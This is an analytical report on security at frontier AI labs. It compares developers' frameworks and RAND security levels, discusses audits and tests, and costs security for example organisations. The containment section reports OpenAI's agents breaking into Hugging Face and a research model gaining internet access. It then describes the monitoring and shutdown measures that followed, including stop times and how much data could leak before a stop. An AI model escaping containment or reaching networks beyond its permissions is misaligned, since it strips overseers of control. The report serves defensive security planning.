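Leading developers describe their security in different terms, which makes it hard to compare. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists protections for unreleased weights, including encryption, detailed logs and approval by more than one person. The company also screens employees and contractors, and blocks most outgoing connections from the isolated environments where its models run. OpenAI does not state which class of attacker these measures are meant to stop.

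OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches a "High" threshold of dangerous ability, and during development as well for one that reaches "Critical". In August 2026, OpenAI said that its Astra model might be Critical for cybersecurity.

Anthropic's commitments are clearer about which attackers they cover. In May 2025 it activated its ASL-3 standard, which aimed to protect model weights from most thieves, including criminal groups and corporate spies, but not from sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company. RAND's security level 3 (SL3) covers insiders with legitimate access, so meeting ASL-3 is not quite the same as reaching SL3. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its wider safety policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

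Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends level 2 for models that could give substantial help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, level 3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and level 4 for models that could automate it. These are recommendations for models with certain abilities, so they don't show how well Google protects any particular model.

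The best public estimate of actual security is informal. In her talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, put most frontier labs at about the end of SL2 and moving into SL3. She thought a few might have some SL4 measures and others were much further behind. She also said researchers sometimes still kept weights on laptops, which RAND rules out from SL2 upwards, so her estimate may have been too high for some companies.

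That was in May 2025, and companies have since hired many more security staff. But in the summer of 2026, the Hacktron team broke into OpenAI, and within three days its three members could read the company's code. It is hard to believe that OpenAI was protecting the code at ISL3. One successful attack doesn't prove that it wasn't, though, because a security level is meant to stop most attacks of a given class, not all of them.

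Hacktron's use of an AI model also complicates RAND's attacker classes, which are based on people, time and money, because AI lets a small team do work that once needed a larger one. A lab may therefore have to keep improving its defences just to stay at the same level. On this evidence, outsiders should assume that a determined intelligence service could still steal from the leading labs, and ask for test results before believing otherwise.

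### Training without the live internet

OpenAI made its largest security change of 2026 in response to its own models' behaviour. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company stopped running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It reviewed each type of work before allowing that work to resume. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company redesigned the clusters so that breaking into one program would not be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks.

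OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run for longer. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. The company said the work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring the models took about 20 percent as much computing power as running them.

These measures did not fully contain the models. In September a research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*). Later that month, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reported that the company would no longer let frontier models use the live internet during training. They now use a stored copy of the web (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI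 disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*). A stored copy goes out of date and can't respond as live websites do, so OpenAI has probably given up some useful training tasks.

OpenAI's system now stops a job automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI concluded that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models, and it now monitors every internal use that involves tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

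The change also protects against spies, because a thief inside the training system has fewer ways to send data out. It is still less strict than the SL5 draft, which removes every outside connection, including those that employees use. The 35-second limit also starts only when somebody gives the order. A connection carrying one billion bits per second could send about 4.4 gigabytes in 35 seconds, a small part of a frontier model but enough for thousands of design documents. Under OpenAI's August rules, staff had up to 30 minutes to judge an urgent alert before they were expected to pause the activity, and the same connection could send 225 gigabytes in that time. Faster detection would therefore reduce the loss more than a faster stop.

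### What auditors and tests can establish

OpenAI's framework mentions certification under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and SOC 2 Type II audits. In a Type II audit, an outside firm checks whether an organisation's controls worked over a period of months, which provides stronger evidence than a Type I certificate such as METR's. But neither kind of certificate means that anyone has tried to break in with the skill of an intelligence agency. OpenAI also commissions simulated attacks, which come closer to such a test.

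Reuters reported in early December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The commitments, made under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, are voluntary. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that deadline, so auditors may start work before they know what to check against. The audits will be much more useful if the companies can't choose which systems the auditors see.

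OpenAI has supported stronger outside checks in principle. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, asks governments to require developers to secure their systems and to support independent assessments. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing a frontier reinforcement-learning run. Auditors could then test specific claims in these documents, such as the claim that no single compromised program can reach the internet.

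Readers of an audit need to know what the testers were allowed to do. A one-week attempt to break in from outside the network is a very different test from a three-month attempt that starts with an employee's laptop. A useful summary would include the class of attacker the testers imitated, the systems that were off limits, the number of serious flaws they found, and how many of those the company had repaired by a stated date. It can do this without describing the flaws.

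A few successful tests are also weak evidence that a security measure works. If security staff stop all 20 test attempts to follow an employee through a locked door, the organisation can be 95 percent confident only that the true failure rate is below about 14 percent. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 percent would take about 300 attempts without a failure. An organisation should therefore repeat cheap tests often and use its few expensive ones to look for weaknesses.

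Planted documents can reveal a leak that other controls missed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include them at ISL4, where each group receives a slightly different version of a sensitive text. With two possible wordings in each of six places, an organisation can make 64 versions, enough to give each of 50 readers a different one. If a copy appears outside, its wording shows whose it was. The method fails if the leaker paraphrases the text. Changing the wording is safer than changing the technical settings, because an engineer who trusted a false setting could ruin an expensive training run.

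### What government help brings

A government can provide security help that a company can't buy. It can check applicants against secret records, warn that a foreign service has targeted a particular researcher, and inspect a building to the standard it uses for its own secrets. Thiergart also suggested that intelligence agencies could carry out mock attacks on AI companies. Governments could offer cheaper power or exemptions from building rules to companies that reached SL4 or SL5.

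She thought companies could not simply adopt the government's system, because clearances take too long, strict compartments would slow research too much, and few engineers would move to a data centre in the desert. Labs also employ many foreign researchers they could not replace, so she wanted a new vetting system open to them. RAND's ISL5, by contrast, limits some insights to people cleared by a single country. An American rule of this kind would be especially awkward for Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

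Some critics think that AI companies have avoided duties that come with sensitive work. In Marketplace's *AI labs are becoming espionage targets* (2026), Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, said that AI companies handle technology important to defence without the security and oversight expected of defence contractors. She added that some might not want to work under the same rules.

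A company that accepts help comes to depend on the people who provide it. If its researchers need clearances, the government can stop a project by withdrawing them, and American courts are unlikely to intervene. An agency that approves a building can set conditions on the work inside it. The rules that the NSA reportedly proposed for cryptography would go further by giving the agency a first look at important results. Such a company may also be reluctant to criticise the government in public.

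Companies can limit their dependence on the government by keeping their own vetting and most of their research outside its system. They can accept warnings and mock attacks from the government without requiring clearances for everyone. Where clearances are unavoidable, the contract should set out the criteria, the time limit for a decision and what happens to the project if the government withdraws its approval. These terms would not bind a government that changed the law, but they would make an arbitrary decision easier to challenge.

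### A theory group of 20

Suppose 20 researchers study the theory of AI safety. They own no valuable weights, and their main secrets are unpublished ideas, so ISL2 is a sensible level for the whole group. For its most sensitive project, the group can add a written access list and require everyone to use the group's computers.

This might cost about $80,000 a year: $12,000 for replacing laptops, $50,000 for a part-time administrator and $20,000 for an outside security test. Each researcher would also lose about a day a year to training. The group should not attempt ISL4. It has too few people to rotate jobs and run a separate security team, and an intelligence service could still try to recruit one of the 20.

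The group has to decide in advance what it would do with a much more dangerous idea, such as a cheap way to give models a harmful ability. It could stop writing about the idea in shared documents, limit discussion to the people who already know, and ask an organisation with secure rooms to take over the work. It could also drop the idea. Without a plan, researchers would probably keep discussing it in the same chat channel until somebody objected.

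Its tests can be simple:

- Every three months, the administrator compares the list of accounts with the list of staff and tries to log in as someone who has left.
- A trusted outsider sends researchers a convincing email that asks for an unpublished draft.
- One researcher pretends to have lost a laptop, and the others time how long it takes to lock it remotely.
- The administrator hides a fake password in a shared folder and sets an alarm to go off if anyone uses it. A colleague then uses it to check that the alarm works.

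If a former member's login still works, the group has not reached ISL2, whatever its written policy requires. Before spending money on anything more advanced, it should find out why nobody closed the account.

### An evaluator that holds other companies' secrets

An evaluator with 60 staff has a harder problem, because a leak would hurt its clients and could end its access to their models. It should protect clients' material at ISL3 and use ISL2 for research it intends to publish. If a client protects something at ISL4, the evaluator's staff should read it on the client's premises. Otherwise a thief who couldn't break into the client could attack the evaluator instead. For the same reason, the evaluator should avoid storing model weights.

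If 40 employees handle clients' material and the restrictions take up 5 percent of their time, the evaluator loses the equivalent of two full-time employees. It would probably also need two full-time security staff. At $300,000 per person, the lost time and the security staff would together cost $1.2 million a year, before equipment and outside tests. Clients could share the bill according to a published formula, so that no single company gains influence by paying most of it.

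Independence also affects where evaluators keep their notes. An evaluator can use a client's computer to read the client's code, but the client may be able to see everything on that machine. The evaluator should therefore write its conclusions on its own systems, leaving out the technical details it doesn't need.

The most revealing tests would recreate situations in which staff could make mistakes under pressure. In one, a caller pretends to be a journalist and asks whether the evaluator is testing an unreleased model. Staff pass if they give the standard reply, whether or not the evaluator is testing one. In another, a tester poses as an engineer from the client and asks for a report through an unapproved channel. A week after each project ends, someone outside the team checks whether any former members can still open its files and whether copies remain on their laptops.

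Clients will want evidence that these controls work, but one client's testers shouldn't see another client's secrets. Those testers can instead attack a copy of the evaluator's system that contains invented material. A Type II audit would then show whether staff followed the same procedures for the rest of the year. The evaluator would have to refuse a client's request for the right to inspect everything, because that would expose other clients' secrets.

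### A frontier lab

A frontier lab with 3,000 employees should apply different security levels to different assets and staff. It could protect the weights of its best models at SL4 and start work on the buildings, chips and suppliers it would need for SL5. The 100 people who know its most valuable unpublished methods could work at ISL4, another 1,500 researchers and engineers at ISL3, and everyone else at ISL2.

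Suppose each researcher's work is worth $1 million a year. If ISL4 slows the group of 100 by 20 percent, the lab loses $20 million a year. If ISL3 slows the other 1,500 by 3 percent, it loses $45 million. Small delays for many people can cost more than severe restrictions on a few, so the lab should measure how long people wait for ordinary approvals.

The $65 million total is just under three-fifths of the $110 million that one good technique might be worth to a rival. If the lab would lose as much as the rival gained, these measures would pay for themselves by preventing about three thefts of such techniques every five years. This estimate leaves out the cost of buildings and monitoring, as well as the value of the weights and any harm to the public.

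A lab of this size can afford demanding tests, and it should define failure before they begin.

| Test | What would count as failure |
|---|---|
| Outside testers spend three months in the network with an ordinary engineer's account | They open a marked file in a restricted compartment |
| Staff try to send out a dummy file as large as a frontier model | Nobody stops the transfer before it finishes |
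| A tester leaves a harmless recorder in an executive meeting room | It is still there after the next routine search |
| Managers review 100 randomly chosen access rights | More than five belong to people who no longer need them |
| A tester leaks one version of a planted document | Investigators can't tell whose copy it was |
| A director orders a research job to stop, without warning | Output continues after the promised time limit |

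The account test matters most because it covers a dishonest employee, a stolen login and an AI agent with an employee's permissions. Only a few executives should know the date, because otherwise staff may be more careful than usual for three months. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend assessing each compartment separately at ISL4, since a lab that protects one project well may have overlooked a shared backup in another.

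The lab also needs to decide what happens if a compartment fails its test. If the testers open the marked file, managers could stop adding secrets to that compartment until the same testers have tried again without success. The board should approve this rule before the test, while nobody knows whose project it will delay.
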